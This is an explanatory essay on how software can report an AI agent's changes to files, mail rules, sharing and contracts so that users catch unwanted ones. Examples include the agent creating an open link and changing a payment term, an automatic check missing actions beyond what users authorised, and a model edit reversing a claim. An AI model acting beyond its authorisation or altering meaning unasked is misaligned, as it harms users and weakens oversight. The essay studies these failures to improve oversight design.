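In classic Outlook, the manager would find the rule under Home > Rules > Manage Rules & Alerts. The newer versions also have a separate forwarding switch under Settings > Mail > Forwarding. Microsoft's instructions for both don't mention any notice to the user, though there may be one. They do mention a "Keep a copy" option, and the display should always show whether it is on, because if it is off, the user stops receiving the forwarded mail.

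Gmail gives more warning. According to Google's *Automatically forward Gmail messages to another account*, Google first sends a verification link to the new address, so an agent can't start forwarding mail there until the recipient clicks it. Gmail then shows "You are forwarding your email to [email address]" for a week, and it shows a similar notice for filters that forward only certain messages. A manager who is on holiday that week, or who leaves the inbox to the agent, could miss the notice, and the forwarding could continue for months.

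Google tells people who see this notice without having set up forwarding to change their password immediately, because somebody else may have access to the account. That is good advice, and it also shows that forwarding can start without the account's owner knowing. An agent makes the notice harder to interpret, since the cause may be this morning's price update or a thief. The agent's own list should therefore identify every rule it made:

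> The agent set up a rule: messages containing "price list" now go to orders@example.com and no longer stay in your inbox.

The software could also show what the rule would have done to last month's mail, such as "Last month, this would have affected 41 messages." The manager can judge that more easily than a set of conditions.

Delegation gives another person access to a mailbox. In Gmail, that person can read, send and delete the owner's messages, according to Google's *Delegate & collaborate on email*. The list of delegates is in the settings under Accounts and Import. An invited delegate has a week to accept. Until then, the line describing the change should read "Sam can read, send and delete your email if he accepts your invitation by Friday", because the owner can still withdraw the invitation.

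Gmail recently began showing users a banner when someone else has delegated access to their mailbox. In *Stealth Delegation Banner*, Kaye (2026) asked other administrators how to turn it off. He then posted a reply from Google's support team, which said that Google had added the banner to make delegation more transparent and that it would disappear after seven days.

To find a change to a calendar's sharing, the user would have to open that calendar's sharing settings. The change is unlikely to be noticeable in the calendar itself, because appointments look the same to their owner whoever else can read them. The line reporting the change should describe what others have gained: "Everyone in the company can now read the titles of your appointments; before, they could see only when you were busy."

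### Putting the consequences first

The link and the mail rule are the most urgent changes for the manager to see. A list sorted by file or program, the obvious order for changes from so many places, would start with the contract and its 18 new names and probably put these two last, under "Settings". Strangers can open the workbook until the manager closes the link, and anyone who can view it can make a copy that they will still have afterward. The contract still says "60 days", which could be the most expensive mistake, but the manager can correct it at no cost until somebody sends or signs the contract.

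It makes more sense to start with changes in who can see, send or lose something. The link comes first, then the mail rule, then the 30 emails, which have already left the company. The reassigned customers are next, because their previous account owner may have lost access to them. The edits to the contract and the workbook follow. If the agent had already sent the contract, the new payment term would move up too.

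This order also suits people who stop reading early, as the volunteers in the luggage-style search did. A planted-error test could show whether it helps people notice the open link, with one group seeing the changes sorted by file and another seeing the same changes sorted by consequence.

A complete list of changes may make the important ones hard to find. Just saving a file can update its properties, including the time and the name of the person who saved it. If the contract and the workbook each had 12 such changes, the manager's list would grow from 12 entries to 36, and the eight unwanted changes would make up less than a quarter of it instead of two thirds.

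The software should therefore collect every change but give a separate line only to those that matter to the user. The 24 property changes can share one line, "24 routine changes to file details", which the manager can open. The list then has 13 entries. A property such as the author's name needs its own line if a customer will see it.

With this solution, a serious change could end up in the routine group. The developer should decide in advance which kinds of setting are routine, instead of letting a language model choose each time. Any setting that the software doesn't recognise should get its own line. A change in access should never count as routine, even when the user asked for it. A manager who tells the agent to share the prices with 30 customers expects a sharing change, but may not expect a link that anyone can use.

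## Asking before a change or reporting it afterwards

In a propose-and-accept design, a change takes effect only when the user approves it. In an apply-then-report design, the agent makes the change and shows it afterwards, usually with a way to undo it. In the case of the manager's price workbook, the first design keeps strangers out unless the manager agrees to the new link, while the second lets them open the workbook until the manager reads the report and closes the link.

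Several designs fall between these two.

| Design | What the user sees | When a change takes effect | If the user does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose-and-accept | Each change, with the old and new content | When the user approves it | The change doesn't happen, and the job may stop there |
| Approving a plan | A list of intended steps | As the agent carries out the approved plan | The job doesn't start |
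| Previewing affected cells | The cells that would change, with their new contents | When the user confirms | The workbook stays as it was |
| Pausing at each consequential step | The current step, with an explanation | One step at a time | The workbook stays half-finished |
| Working on a copy | A finished copy beside the original | When the user replaces the original | The original stays in use while the copy goes out of date |
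| Apply-then-report | A list of finished changes | Immediately | Every change stays, including the unwanted ones |

*AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026) applies propose-and-accept to email. The user can edit a single paragraph of the agent's draft, delete it or ask for a rewrite, and the agent sends nothing until the user confirms. The paper demonstrates the tool with worked examples instead of a user study, so it isn't clear whether people catch more mistakes with it.

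Working on a copy suits the contract and the workbook. It does little for email, where the copy is a draft and the important change is sending it. It is also awkward for customer records, because colleagues keep updating the originals while the manager reviews the copy, and replacing the originals with it could erase their updates.

### A rule for choosing

Asking first takes up the user's time, while reporting afterwards leaves some unwanted changes in place. The choice depends on three quantities:

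- C is the cost of an unwanted change that nobody reverses in time.
- u is the chance that the user notices the change and undoes it in time.
- i × n is the cost of one interruption multiplied by the number of interruptions.

Here, n is the number of questions the user has to answer, on average, to come across one unwanted change. If one change in 50 is unwanted and the software asks about each change separately, n is 50. The software should ask first when:

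C × (1 − u) > i × n

The left side is the average loss from an unwanted change that the agent reports afterwards. The right side is the burden of asking enough questions to catch one such change beforehand.

Suppose an interruption takes 45 seconds of the manager's time, which costs 50 cents at $40 an hour. The figures here and below are only illustrations.

| Unwanted change | Cost if it stays | Chance of undoing it in time | Average loss if reported afterwards | Questions per unwanted change | Cost of asking | Better choice |
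|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy wording in a draft | $20 | 90% | $2 | 100 | $50 | Report afterwards |
| A deleted column that another workbook uses | $300 | 80% | $60 | 20 | $10 | Ask first |
| A price list sent to the wrong customer | $500 | 0% | $500 | 30 | $15 | Ask first |

Asking about the wording edit would be worthwhile if it changed "30 days" to "60 days" in a contract. If that mistake cost $5,000, the average loss would be $500, ten times the cost of asking. But one question just before somebody sends or signs the contract would protect the manager as well as 100 questions during the editing.

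Better undo can make asking first unnecessary. If the software keeps the deleted column and lists it near the top of the report, the chance that the user restores it in time might rise from 80% to 98%. The average loss then falls to $6, which is less than the cost of asking.

For the email, the software can show all 30 recipients in one list. Even if the manager takes three minutes to check it, that costs $2 instead of $15.

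The rule assumes that users recognise an unwanted change when the software asks about it. If they miss some, the benefit of asking shrinks in proportion to the share they miss.

### How approval becomes routine

*TreeWriter* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a writing tool that puts every AI edit through a confirmation dialog. The dialog shows the original text on the left and the proposed changes highlighted on the right, and the user can amend the proposal before accepting it. In a study, 12 students rated their control over edits at 5.0 out of 7, compared with 3.75 for Google Docs with the Gemini assistant. Many still said they often accepted suggestions without inspecting them closely.

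Zhang and colleagues' study suggests that a clear comparison of old and new text isn't enough to make people read it. The researchers didn't plant errors or count careless approvals, so the study gives no detection rate.

Users of Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, approve 93% of permission prompts according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). New users avoid the prompts by automatically approving everything in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users give the agent more freedom, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

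A careful reviewer can also have a high approval rate, because most of an agent's actions are fine. A perfect reviewer would approve 746 of the manager's 754 changes, or 99%. Experience may also have given Claude Code's regular users good reason to trust it.

In a test by Anthropic, a research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work in a coding environment. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

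These testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than the manager. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have been the fastest clickers, so fatigue may explain only part of the decline. Anthropic used the results to justify removing most of the prompts from its product, so an independent replication would be valuable. Even so, 13.6% is low enough that a designer shouldn't count an approval as evidence that somebody checked the change.

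If the manager caught the same share of unwanted changes, asking about the deleted column would save an average of $8 (13.6% of $60) but cost $10, so it would no longer be worthwhile. Asking about the emails would still save an average of $68 and cost $15. Routine approval therefore weakens the case for asking about moderate risks more than the case for asking about serious ones. If attention declines with each prompt, questions about harmless wording also make the manager more likely to miss the wrong recipient.

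### What people notice in a plan

People seem to pay more attention to plans than to permission prompts. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented but only 3% of its permission prompts. However, users may reject a sound plan because they want something different.

*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent that lets users edit its plan before it starts. In the paper's study of 12 people, seven edited plans, usually to add personal preferences. A manager could do the same, for example by adding "Don't change who can open the workbook."

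Finding a fault in an agent's plan is hard. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 people six everyday jobs to do with an agent in a simulation. The agent's initial plans were sound for three jobs and flawed for the other three. Among people who couldn't edit the plans, only 3% to 21% distrusted a flawed one, depending on the job and the group.

Those figures make people look more gullible than they were. One of the flawed plans, for repaying a credit card, produced the right result in more than 70% of runs, so trusting it was often reasonable. A plan for exchanging currency is a fairer test. It never worked without editing, because it put two transactions in one step and the agent could carry out only one action per step. Only 11% of one group and 20% of the other distrusted it. The plan read well, and people could see the fault only if they knew how the agent would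 carry it out.

Editing helped a little with this job, raising the success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%. It also made the three sound plans worse. Their quality was rated 5 out of 5 at the start, but averaged between 4.3 and 4.8 after people had the chance to edit them.

A sound plan can also lead to the wrong result. Of the 717 cases with a high-quality plan that He and colleagues examined, about a third failed. In nearly half of those failures, the agent chose the right action but got a detail wrong. Their agent used GPT-3.5, an old model, and current agents probably fail much less often. But the manager's misdirected email is the same kind of mistake. "Email the affected customers" is a good plan, but it doesn't show that one message will go to the wrong person.

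Approving each step can catch an agent's mistakes, but not reliably. In a trip-planning job, the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Among people who couldn't edit the plan, the success rate was 6% when the agent carried it out alone and 23% when they could correct each step. Across all six jobs, though, approving each step didn't consistently improve results, so a designer can't assume that more checkpoints will make the result safer. Editing the plan and correcting steps also both required more mental effort.

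### Asking fewer questions

*Magentic-UI* reduces how often the agent asks for approval by sorting actions according to whether the user can reverse them. Developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The agent asks before uploading a file, which is always irreversible, but scrolls a page without asking because scrolling never is. Clicking a button may be irreversible, so a language model decides whether each click needs approval.

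The preferences of the study's participants mostly fit this decision rule. They wanted to approve payments and emails, but six of the 12 considered approval unnecessary for adding an item to a shopping cart. Three found it excessive to have to approve a revised plan after requesting the change themselves. Two would have accepted more questions than necessary. The group was small and already familiar with agents.

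Anthropic uses a similar division in Claude Code's auto mode. The agent edits files inside the project without asking because programmers can review those edits in their version history. Another model checks riskier actions and decides whether to block them. In the test with 1,053 people, this check stopped 89% of the dangerous commands. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps.

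The check did less well in an earlier test, missing 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. The manager's request could lead to the same mistake, because "tell the affected customers" authorises a mailing but not a message to the wrong person. A check for destructive actions may also miss "60 days", because it destroys nothing. So although an automatic check can replace many questions, the user still needs a report.

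For the manager's job, the agent could ask three questions beforehand, about the actions that are hardest to undo: the mailing and its list of recipients, the open link, and the new mail rule. The other 722 changes could go in the report, provided the software had saved the old content first. The agent should also ask before it sends the contract to anyone.

### When the user comes back too late

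A report afterwards helps only if the user reads it. Some participants in the *Magentic-UI* study checked the agent's work only when something looked wrong, so an incorrect but plausible payment term or price wouldn't prompt them to check. One participant noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it." Two others returned to a task and found it hard to work out what had happened.

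Other people may also act on a change before the user sees the report. Suppose the agent finishes at 10:42, and at 11:00 a colleague quotes a customer the mistaken price from the workbook. When the manager reads the report at 2:00 and restores the formula, the workbook is correct again, but the customer still has the wrong quote.

The chance of undoing a change in time is therefore much lower than the chance that the Undo button works. If the button works 99% of the time, but the manager reads the report before anybody uses the file only 60% of the time, the chance of undoing the change in time is 59%. The average loss from the deleted column then rises from $60 to about $122. This is a good reason to ask first about changes to shared files, even when the software can restore them perfectly.

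Another solution is to delay the consequences of the change. The agent could finish the workbook but keep the new version from colleagues until the manager has opened the report. If colleagues can't wait, the file could carry a notice such as "An agent changed these prices at 10:42. Nobody has reviewed them yet." The notice wouldn't stop a colleague from quoting a wrong price, but it would give them a reason to check.

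Propose-and-accept can stall when the user is away. If the agent asks a question at 10:05 and the manager is in meetings until 2:00, the agent makes no progress for almost four hours. Several participants in the study wanted to leave the agent running in the background, and one said that watching it constantly "defeats the whole purpose". The agent could do the reversible work first and save its questions for one interruption. Two participants preferred that to answering questions one at a time.

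### Rejecting one change but keeping another

Some changes depend on others, so an "accept" or "reject" button beside each one can mislead the user into thinking that every change can be decided separately. Suppose the agent adds a discount column to the workbook and then writes a price formula that uses it. If the manager rejects the column but accepts the formula, the prices turn into errors.

If the agent changes the supplier's name in the contract's definition and in 17 other places, and the manager rejects only the new definition, the contract will use two names for the same company. The manager may not notice, because each remaining edit looks fine on its own.

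People seem to be aware of this danger even when they can't see the connections. In the early study by Sabouri and colleagues, five of the eight participants hesitated to correct a step because they couldn't predict the effect on later ones. In the next version of the tool, the agent redid any affected steps in a new branch and kept the original sequence, so users could switch between the two. Fifteen of the 16 people in the later study used this feature.

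Branching makes it safer to experiment but creates new work to review. If the manager corrects step three, the agent may write different formulas in steps four to seven, and the manager's earlier approval doesn't cover them. The display should mark these formulas as new.

A simpler solution is to show the connection before the user decides:

> The new price formula uses this column. Reject both, or keep both?

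Software can find this connection by reading the formula's cell references. Connections between clauses are harder to find, and a language model may miss some. When it's unclear whether clauses are connected, the software could suggest that the user review them together.

Users may also want to approve only part of a change. Four participants in the *Magentic-UI* study asked for a third option besides approving or rejecting an action. The manager might want to send the email to 29 customers and correct the address for the last one, and shouldn't have to reject the whole mailing to do so.

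### Undoing a change after further work

Suppose the manager spends half an hour improving other clauses in the contract before noticing "60 days". An ordinary Undo command reverses the most recent edit first, so the manager would have to undo that half-hour of work to reach the agent's mistake. Restoring the version from before the agent started would also remove that work.

The display therefore needs an undo button for each entry that reverses only that change. If nobody has edited the same words since, the software can simply restore "30 days" and leave the rest of the contract unchanged.

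It becomes harder if the manager has already changed "60 days" to "60 working days". Restoring the original words would discard the manager's own edit, while leaving the clause alone would keep the agent's mistake. The software should show all three versions and let the manager choose:

> Before the agent: 30 days. After the agent: 60 days. Now: 60 working days.

The same test works for customer records. Before restoring an old account owner, the software checks whether the current owner is still the one the agent entered. If so, it can safely restore the old one. If a colleague has since assigned the customer to somebody else, the software should leave that record unchanged and show the manager a message: "Two account owners were restored. Priya changed the third at 11:20, so it stays as it is."

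## Showing edits to text documents

An undo button for a single edit works only if the software can identify where that edit begins and ends. The software can record edits as they happen or reconstruct them afterwards by comparing two versions of the document.

Tracked changes reflect how an edit was made. If a colleague replaces "30" with "60" in a contract clause, Word marks "30" as deleted and "60" as inserted. If an agent pastes in a new copy of the whole clause, Word marks the entire old clause as deleted and the new one as inserted, even though only one digit differs.

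A comparison matches the text that the two versions share, regardless of how the editor made the changes. It can narrow both edits down to "30" and "60", and it finds them even if tracking was off. However, it can't show who made a change, so if a colleague corrects a typo while the agent is working, the correction appears among the agent's edits.

An agent's developer can combine the two methods. The software saves the contract just before and just after the job, compares the copies, and writes the differences into the file as tracked changes under the agent's name. The manager can then accept or reject each change in Word.

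### Aligning two sentences

Comparison software often looks for the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occur in both versions in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. It then marks the remaining words in the old version as deletions and the remaining words in the new version as insertions.

Suppose the old text is "pay within 30 days" and the new text is "pay in full within 60 days". The software fills in a table with a row for each old word and a column for each new one. Each cell contains the length of the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, up to that row and column. If the row's word matches the column's, the cell's number is one more than the number diagonally up and to the left. If not, it is the larger of the numbers directly above and to the left. Neighbours outside the table count as zero.

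| | pay | in | full | within | 60 | days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pay | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| within | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 30 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| days | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The 3 in the bottom right corner means the versions share three words in the same order. The software works back from that corner to identify them as "pay", "within" and "days". It strikes out "30" and marks "in", "full" and "60" as new.

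The main alternative is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. Here the distance is three, counting two insertions and the replacement of "30" by "60". InkSync uses this method to align its suggestions word by word. The method suits readers because the display can put the old number directly beside the new one.

Both methods work on any unit of text, and the unit affects how easy a change is to see. Suppose the payment clause in the manager's contract has 120 words and includes the sentence "The customer shall pay each invoice within 30 days."

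| Unit | Struck-out text | Added text |
|---|---|---|
| Character | 3 | 6 |
| Word | 30 | 60 |
| Sentence | The customer shall pay each invoice within 30 days. | The customer shall pay each invoice within 60 days. |
| Paragraph | All 120 words of the clause | All 120 words again, with one different |

Comparing text character by character produces the smallest marks, but they can be unreadable. If "shall" becomes "may", the software keeps the "a" that the two words share and marks the fragments on either side of it. Comparing whole words is a better default for prose.

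Software can compare text using several units in turn. npm's *WikEd Diff* describes a comparison tool for Wikipedia text that splits the text into paragraphs, then sentences, words and characters. *Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026), a survey of research on text revision, describes a similar process in which software divides both versions into units, matches the old units to the new ones, and then looks for differences within each pair. A mistake in an early step carries over into the later ones. If the software matches the old payment clause to the wrong new clause, even a perfect word comparison will be useless.

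### Rewritten, moved and reformatted text

Suppose the agent also rephrases the payment sentence as "Each invoice is payable by the customer within 60 days." The old and new sentences share at most four words in the same order, so the software strikes out five words and adds six. The old and new numbers of days are among these 11 marked words. If the agent rewrites the whole clause this way, the manager sees either scattered fragments or one long deletion followed by one long insertion. Either way, the manager has to compare the two clauses unaided.

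Lan and colleagues say that comparing strings of text often misses paraphrases and moved text. Newer methods match passages by meaning and can link "shall pay" to "is payable by". This helps the software put related passages side by side, but it should still show any changes between them, because two sentences with similar meanings can differ over when payment is due.

Moved text causes trouble because a common subsequence must appear in the same order in both versions. If two paragraphs swap places, only one of them can stay in the sequence, so the software shows the other as deleted in one place and added in another. Wikipedia's two-column comparison used to do this. According to Wikimedia Deutschland, the German organisation that led the fix, volunteers first had to check whether a paragraph had been moved or deleted, then look for changes inside it.

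The repaired version marks moved paragraphs with small arrows and highlights the edits within them. In one example, a paragraph about the smallest dog moves down the page and "merely" becomes "only". The developers had to decide how much a paragraph could change and still count as the same one. If the limit is too strict, an edited paragraph looks deleted again, and if it is too loose, the software may pair two different clauses that use similar legal phrases.

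The marks also have to be easy to see. In *Visual diff is missing a paragraph removal*, a bug report on Wikimedia Phabricator, where Wikipedia's developers track their work, a user complained that the display had missed a deletion. The paragraph had actually moved, but the arrow showing the move was tiny and nothing marked the paragraph's original position. When someone explained this, the user replied that they wouldn't have noticed the arrow without knowing what to look for.

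Splitting a paragraph in two can be worse. In a display described in another report on Wikimedia Phabricator, the split paragraph looks deleted and re-added, and a changed word inside it isn't marked separately. People could overlook vandalism as a result, according to the report. In the manager's contract, an agent that put the payment sentence in its own paragraph could hide "60 days" in the same way.

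Moving a clause can change the meaning of a contract even if its wording stays the same. An exception that moves from the delivery section to the payment section may apply to different obligations. The display should therefore include a line such as "Moved from Delivery to Payment, with one word changed" and let the manager jump to either place.

Formatting changes cause a simpler problem by adding too many marks. If the agent standardises the fonts and spacing of a 12-page contract, Word may add dozens of formatting notes to the margin, while the change to "60" gets one small mark. The display can combine the formatting changes into one line that the manager can open, such as "Formatting changed in 70 places".

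Formatting changes that affect meaning need their own line. If an agent strikes through a sentence, the words stay in the file but readers will take them as deleted. Changes to automatic numbering also need a line, because if a new heading turns clause 7 into clause 8, a typed reference to "clause 7" now leads to the wrong clause.

### How much AI editors change

These problems get worse when the editor is a language model, because models tend to rewrite more than people do. *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compared Wikipedia's volunteer editors with a January 2024 version of GPT-4, which is now an old model.

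The researchers took 200 passages that editors had rewritten to make them more neutral, and had GPT-4 rewrite each original under four sets of instructions. On average, GPT-4 added or removed 13.88 words, compared with 3.79 for the human editors, not counting common words such as "the". In one passage, the editor deleted only "unfortunately", while GPT-4 deleted it and made many other changes.

GPT-4 removed 79% of the words that the editors had removed, so it usually found the problem. But the editors had removed only 37% of the words that GPT-4 removed. GPT-4 also added more words than it removed, while the editors removed more than they added. Additions take longer to review because the reader has to check whether they are true.

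The extra changes weren't necessarily bad. In a separate test, 147 people compared the rewrites without knowing who had made them, and chose GPT-4's version as the more neutral about 70% of the time, though they were recruited online and weren't experienced Wikipedia editors. The office manager would still have to read every change to find the few that matter.

Telling GPT-4 to change only what was necessary made its removals match the editors' more often, but it also missed more of the editors' removals. With the simpler of the two prompting methods, the share of its removals that matched the editors' rose from 37% to 47%, and the share of the editors' removals that it found fell from 77% to 67%.

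Newer models also make larger edits than people. Queiroz Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, selected 200 edits from an earlier experiment in which people revised summaries of computer science papers. They asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to improve the same text.

| Size of edit | People | Models with general instructions | Models told to match the size of the human edit |
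|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 10% | 0% | 1% |
| Phrase | 53% | 14% | 46% |
| Sentence or more | 37% | 86% | 53% |

The researchers chose the 200 edits for variety, so the figures for people don't represent ordinary editing. Across all the edits in that experiment, people changed a sentence or more about 29% of the time. The last column is the most useful for designers because it shows that a clear instruction greatly reduces oversized edits but leaves many. The instruction also made the models less helpful with the weakest summaries, so a designer who wants small edits may have to accept more modest improvements.

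*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared students' own revisions of 86 essays with revisions by three smaller commercial models. All three models replaced much more of the vocabulary than the students did. In one example, an edit for grammar nearly reversed a student's claim, which would be more worrying in a contract. The student had written that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons", but the edited essay said that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

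The model had also received an expert's advice on improving the essay, which could cover its claims and evidence, so this wasn't purely a test of grammar correction. The example still shows that it is risky to judge an edit by its size or label. "Do not outweigh" appears in both versions, and a reader who skims the marks might mistake the new nouns for better wording.

Translation shows a similar difference. In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026), a human editor changed 52.2% of the segments in human drafts, while language models changed between 87% and 99%. These ratios can't predict the number of edits in the manager's document, because contracts, essays and translations are too different. But models changed more than human editors consistently enough that a display should be designed to show whole rewritten sentences, even when the user asks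 for a small correction.

### Keeping edits small

An agent's software can limit rewriting by requiring the agent to submit edits instead of a new document. In *FilingLoop* (2026), a test of agents that revise company disclosures, the agent submits a list of edits, each with an exact quotation from the draft and its replacement. The quotation must have at least five words and occur only once in the draft.

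With this format, text outside the quotations can't change by accident. The minimum length also keeps the agent from confusing similar terms. If "30 days" occurs in both the payment clause and the notice clause, the agent has to quote enough of the sentence to show which one it means. The software rejects any quotation that doesn't identify a single passage and sends the agent a list of the failed edits and the reasons. The manager should see any edits that still fail at the end, for example "One of 18 name changes failed because the text had changed."

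A five-word quotation is longer than most corrections, so the display still needs to compare the old and new text word by word. Otherwise, a change to one number would look like a change to a whole phrase. An agent can also quote an entire paragraph and replace it, which follows the format but defeats its purpose. If an edit changes more than half of a sentence and the user didn't ask for rewriting, the software could send it back to the agent. If the agent can't make the edit smaller, the display should label it "Rewritten sentence" and show both versions in full.

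### Putting changes of meaning first

Even when all the edits are small, users can miss the important one if the display lists them in page order or by size. *MindCopilot* (2026), a paper on evaluating how people write with language models, gives the example of a temperature that changes from 273 K to 298 K. Character-based edit distance counts this as a trivial edit because only two digits differ, although it changes a fact.

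Lan and colleagues describe a common division between surface edits, such as spelling and formatting, and edits that change meaning, such as new information and factual corrections. Software can't always distinguish the two, but it can detect many risky edits with simple rules.

| What to look for | Example | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers and dates | "30 days" becomes "60 days" | The money arrives a month later |
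| Names | "payable to Alder" becomes "payable to Birch" | A different company gets the money |
| Negations and exceptions | "may not resell" becomes "may resell" | A ban disappears |
| Words of obligation | "shall receive" becomes "may receive" | A duty becomes a choice |

The last example comes from *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), a test of how well language models find planted faults in contracts. In it, a promise of overtime pay is changed to let management decide whether to pay it, which breaks US employment law. The same guidance covers a change from "will comply" to "shall make reasonable efforts to comply", which weakens the commitment without clearly breaking the law. A rule that treated every new "shall" as a stronger duty would mislabel this change, so the software should point out the new wording and let the reader interpret it.

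Rules based on words and numbers also miss some changes of meaning. For example, the reversed sentence about self-driving cars contains no new number, date or negation. A language model could look for such cases, but it should only be able to move edits up the list, not down. Otherwise, one mistake could put the "60 days" edit among the spelling corrections.

Names create a different difficulty in the manager's contract. If every changed name goes to the top, the 18 replacements of the supplier's name will push the payment term down to nineteenth place. The software should therefore group identical replacements before it sorts the list. The contract then needs only two lines:

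> The payment clause changed from 30 days to 60 days. The supplier's name changed from Alder Supplies to Birch Supplies in 18 places, and the old name no longer appears.

The manager can now see a new payment term that they didn't ask for. Opening the second line should show each replacement in its sentence, including variants such as "Alder's" or a heading in capitals.

Grouping identical edits requires more caution for numbers than for names. If the agent had changed "30 days" to "60 days" in both the payment clause and the notice clause, the two edits would look the same but affect different rights. The manager might accept one and reject the other, so each should have its own line.

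### Where to put the marks

Four common displays suit different kinds of edit.

| Display | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Marks within the text | A changed word or number in its sentence | A rewritten paragraph becomes hard to read |
| Old and new versions side by side | Rewritten paragraphs | The reader has to look back and forth, and small screens have little room |
| Notes in the margin | Formatting, comments and reasons for a change | Many notes crowd together and drift away from their lines |
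| Clean copy with a list of changes | Reading the result and checking the riskiest edits first | People may read the copy and ignore the list |

There is some evidence that people find it easier to compare alternatives in place. *ABScribe* (2023) describes a writing tool that shows different wordings of a passage inside the document. Participants said this made comparison easier. One explained that with separate versions, they had to remember where one wording was while working out which other to compare it with. Participants also valued seeing whether a new sentence fitted the text around it.

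But these people were choosing between wordings rather than looking for mistakes, so the study can't show which display best helps people catch them. People accepted many false edits shown with InkSync's in-text marks, and many skimmed TreeWriter's side-by-side view, so where the marks appear may matter less than how many there are and which comes first.

A sensible design would first show the manager the clean contract and the two-line list. Clicking the payment line would open that clause with "30" struck out beside "60", so the manager could see what the deadline applies to. The old and new versions of rewritten paragraphs would open side by side, with numbers, names and words of obligation highlighted in both.

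The manager may also want to correct a proposed edit before accepting it. When a user edits the proposed text in the dialog that Zhang and colleagues built for TreeWriter, the dialog updates the comparison to show the final text against the original. This matters if the manager deletes the wrong digit while correcting "60 days" and leaves the contract with "0 days".

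## Unmarked changes in negotiated contracts

If the manager sends the edited contract to Birch Supplies, the supplier's staff also need to see what has changed. Lawyers have long handled this with a redline, a copy that marks every insertion and deletion since the previous draft. Each side expects the other to return a redline with its edits. The recipient reads the marks and skips the clauses that both sides have already checked. This saves hours on a long agreement, but it works only if every change is marked.

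Under the professional standards for the US federal courts of the Seventh Circuit, lawyers who exchange drafts should mark changes from the previous draft or point them out in some other way. The Illinois State Bar Association's opinion *Failure to disclose material alteration of document by lawyer* (1996) quotes this standard in discussing a railway worker's injury claim. The railroad's lawyer had sent a form in which the worker gave up all claims. The worker's lawyer had it retyped to cover only the injury under discussion and returned it signed, without comment.

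The association's committee saw nothing wrong with the narrower wording, because the two sides had never agreed how much the form should cover. It objected that nobody pointed out the change, an omission that seemed designed to make the railroad's lawyer think the form was the same. The committee called this "sharp practice" at the very least, and possibly deceit.

### One's own change and the other side's mistake

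The State Bar of California's *Formal Opinion 2013-189* examines two versions of an imaginary $5 million company sale. The buyer wants the seller to promise not to compete with the company afterwards. The 50-page draft allocates $2 million of the price to that promise near the front, and a section near the back limits the buyer's recovery to the allocated amount if the seller breaks it. A later draft cuts the allocation to $1, so the buyer could recover only $1 if the seller competed.

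In Scenario A, the buyer's own lawyer makes this change, apparently to help with the seller's taxes, without seeing the consequence. The seller's lawyer notices it but says nothing, at the client's request. The California committee found that the seller's lawyer had no duty to speak, because that lawyer hadn't induced the mistake and the parties hadn't agreed on the allocation.

In Scenario B, the seller's lawyer makes the change on purpose, but the redline accidentally omits it. The lawyer then discovers the omission, and the client again asks for silence. According to the committee, the lawyer has done nothing unethical up to that point. Staying silent after that "might be" deceit, active concealment or fraud, depending on the facts, and a lawyer whose client insists on silence may have to consider withdrawing. If the lawyer had left the change out of the redline on purpose, that would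 have been deceitful from the start.

The committee softened its view of Scenario B before it published the opinion. In a draft for public comment, *Formal Opinion Interim No. 11-0002*, it had concluded that silence after the discovery "is" deceit and active concealment. Both versions quote a court's rule that people who choose to speak must tell the whole truth, even if they had no duty to speak. Sending an incomplete redline breaks that rule, because the sender has chosen to tell the recipient what changed but hasn't told them everything. The opinion is advisory and doesn't bind the courts.

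It also doesn't cover clerical errors in recording what the parties have already agreed. For those, the California draft quotes Informal Opinion 86-1518 of the American Bar Association (ABA), the national lawyers' organisation. In the ABA's example, a lawyer notices that the other side's lawyer has accidentally left an agreed provision out of the final contract. The lawyer who notices should tell the other about the error and need not consult the client, because the client has already accepted the provision.

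The State Bar of New Mexico applied the ABA's reasoning to a settlement in which a lawyer had asked for $10,000 and an insurance company had offered $1,400. The company then sent a cheque for $14,000. The bar's committee told the lawyer to disclose the apparent error. Maryland's committee took a different view in 1989, when it found no obligation to reveal that a contract lacked a material term.

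The broader rules come from the ABA's Model Rules, which states can adapt. Rule 4.1 forbids lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of material fact to someone other than their client. It also requires them to disclose a material fact when silence would assist a client's crime or fraud, unless the confidentiality rule prevents it. Rule 8.4(c) prohibits dishonesty, fraud, deceit and misrepresentation in general. Neither rule mentions redlines, but a lawyer who describes a redline as complete, knowing it isn't, would probably break both.

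An agent's mistake could put the manager in either scenario. If "60 days" helps the manager's company and the redline doesn't mark it, the situation resembles Scenario B once the manager finds out. If the agent had instead changed "30 days" to "10 days", making the manager's company pay sooner, Birch might notice and say nothing. Under the ABA's opinion, a lawyer at Birch should speak up if the parties had already agreed on 30 days, but the person reading the contract may be a sales manager rather than a lawyer. The manager whose agent made the mistake therefore can't count on Birch to point it out.

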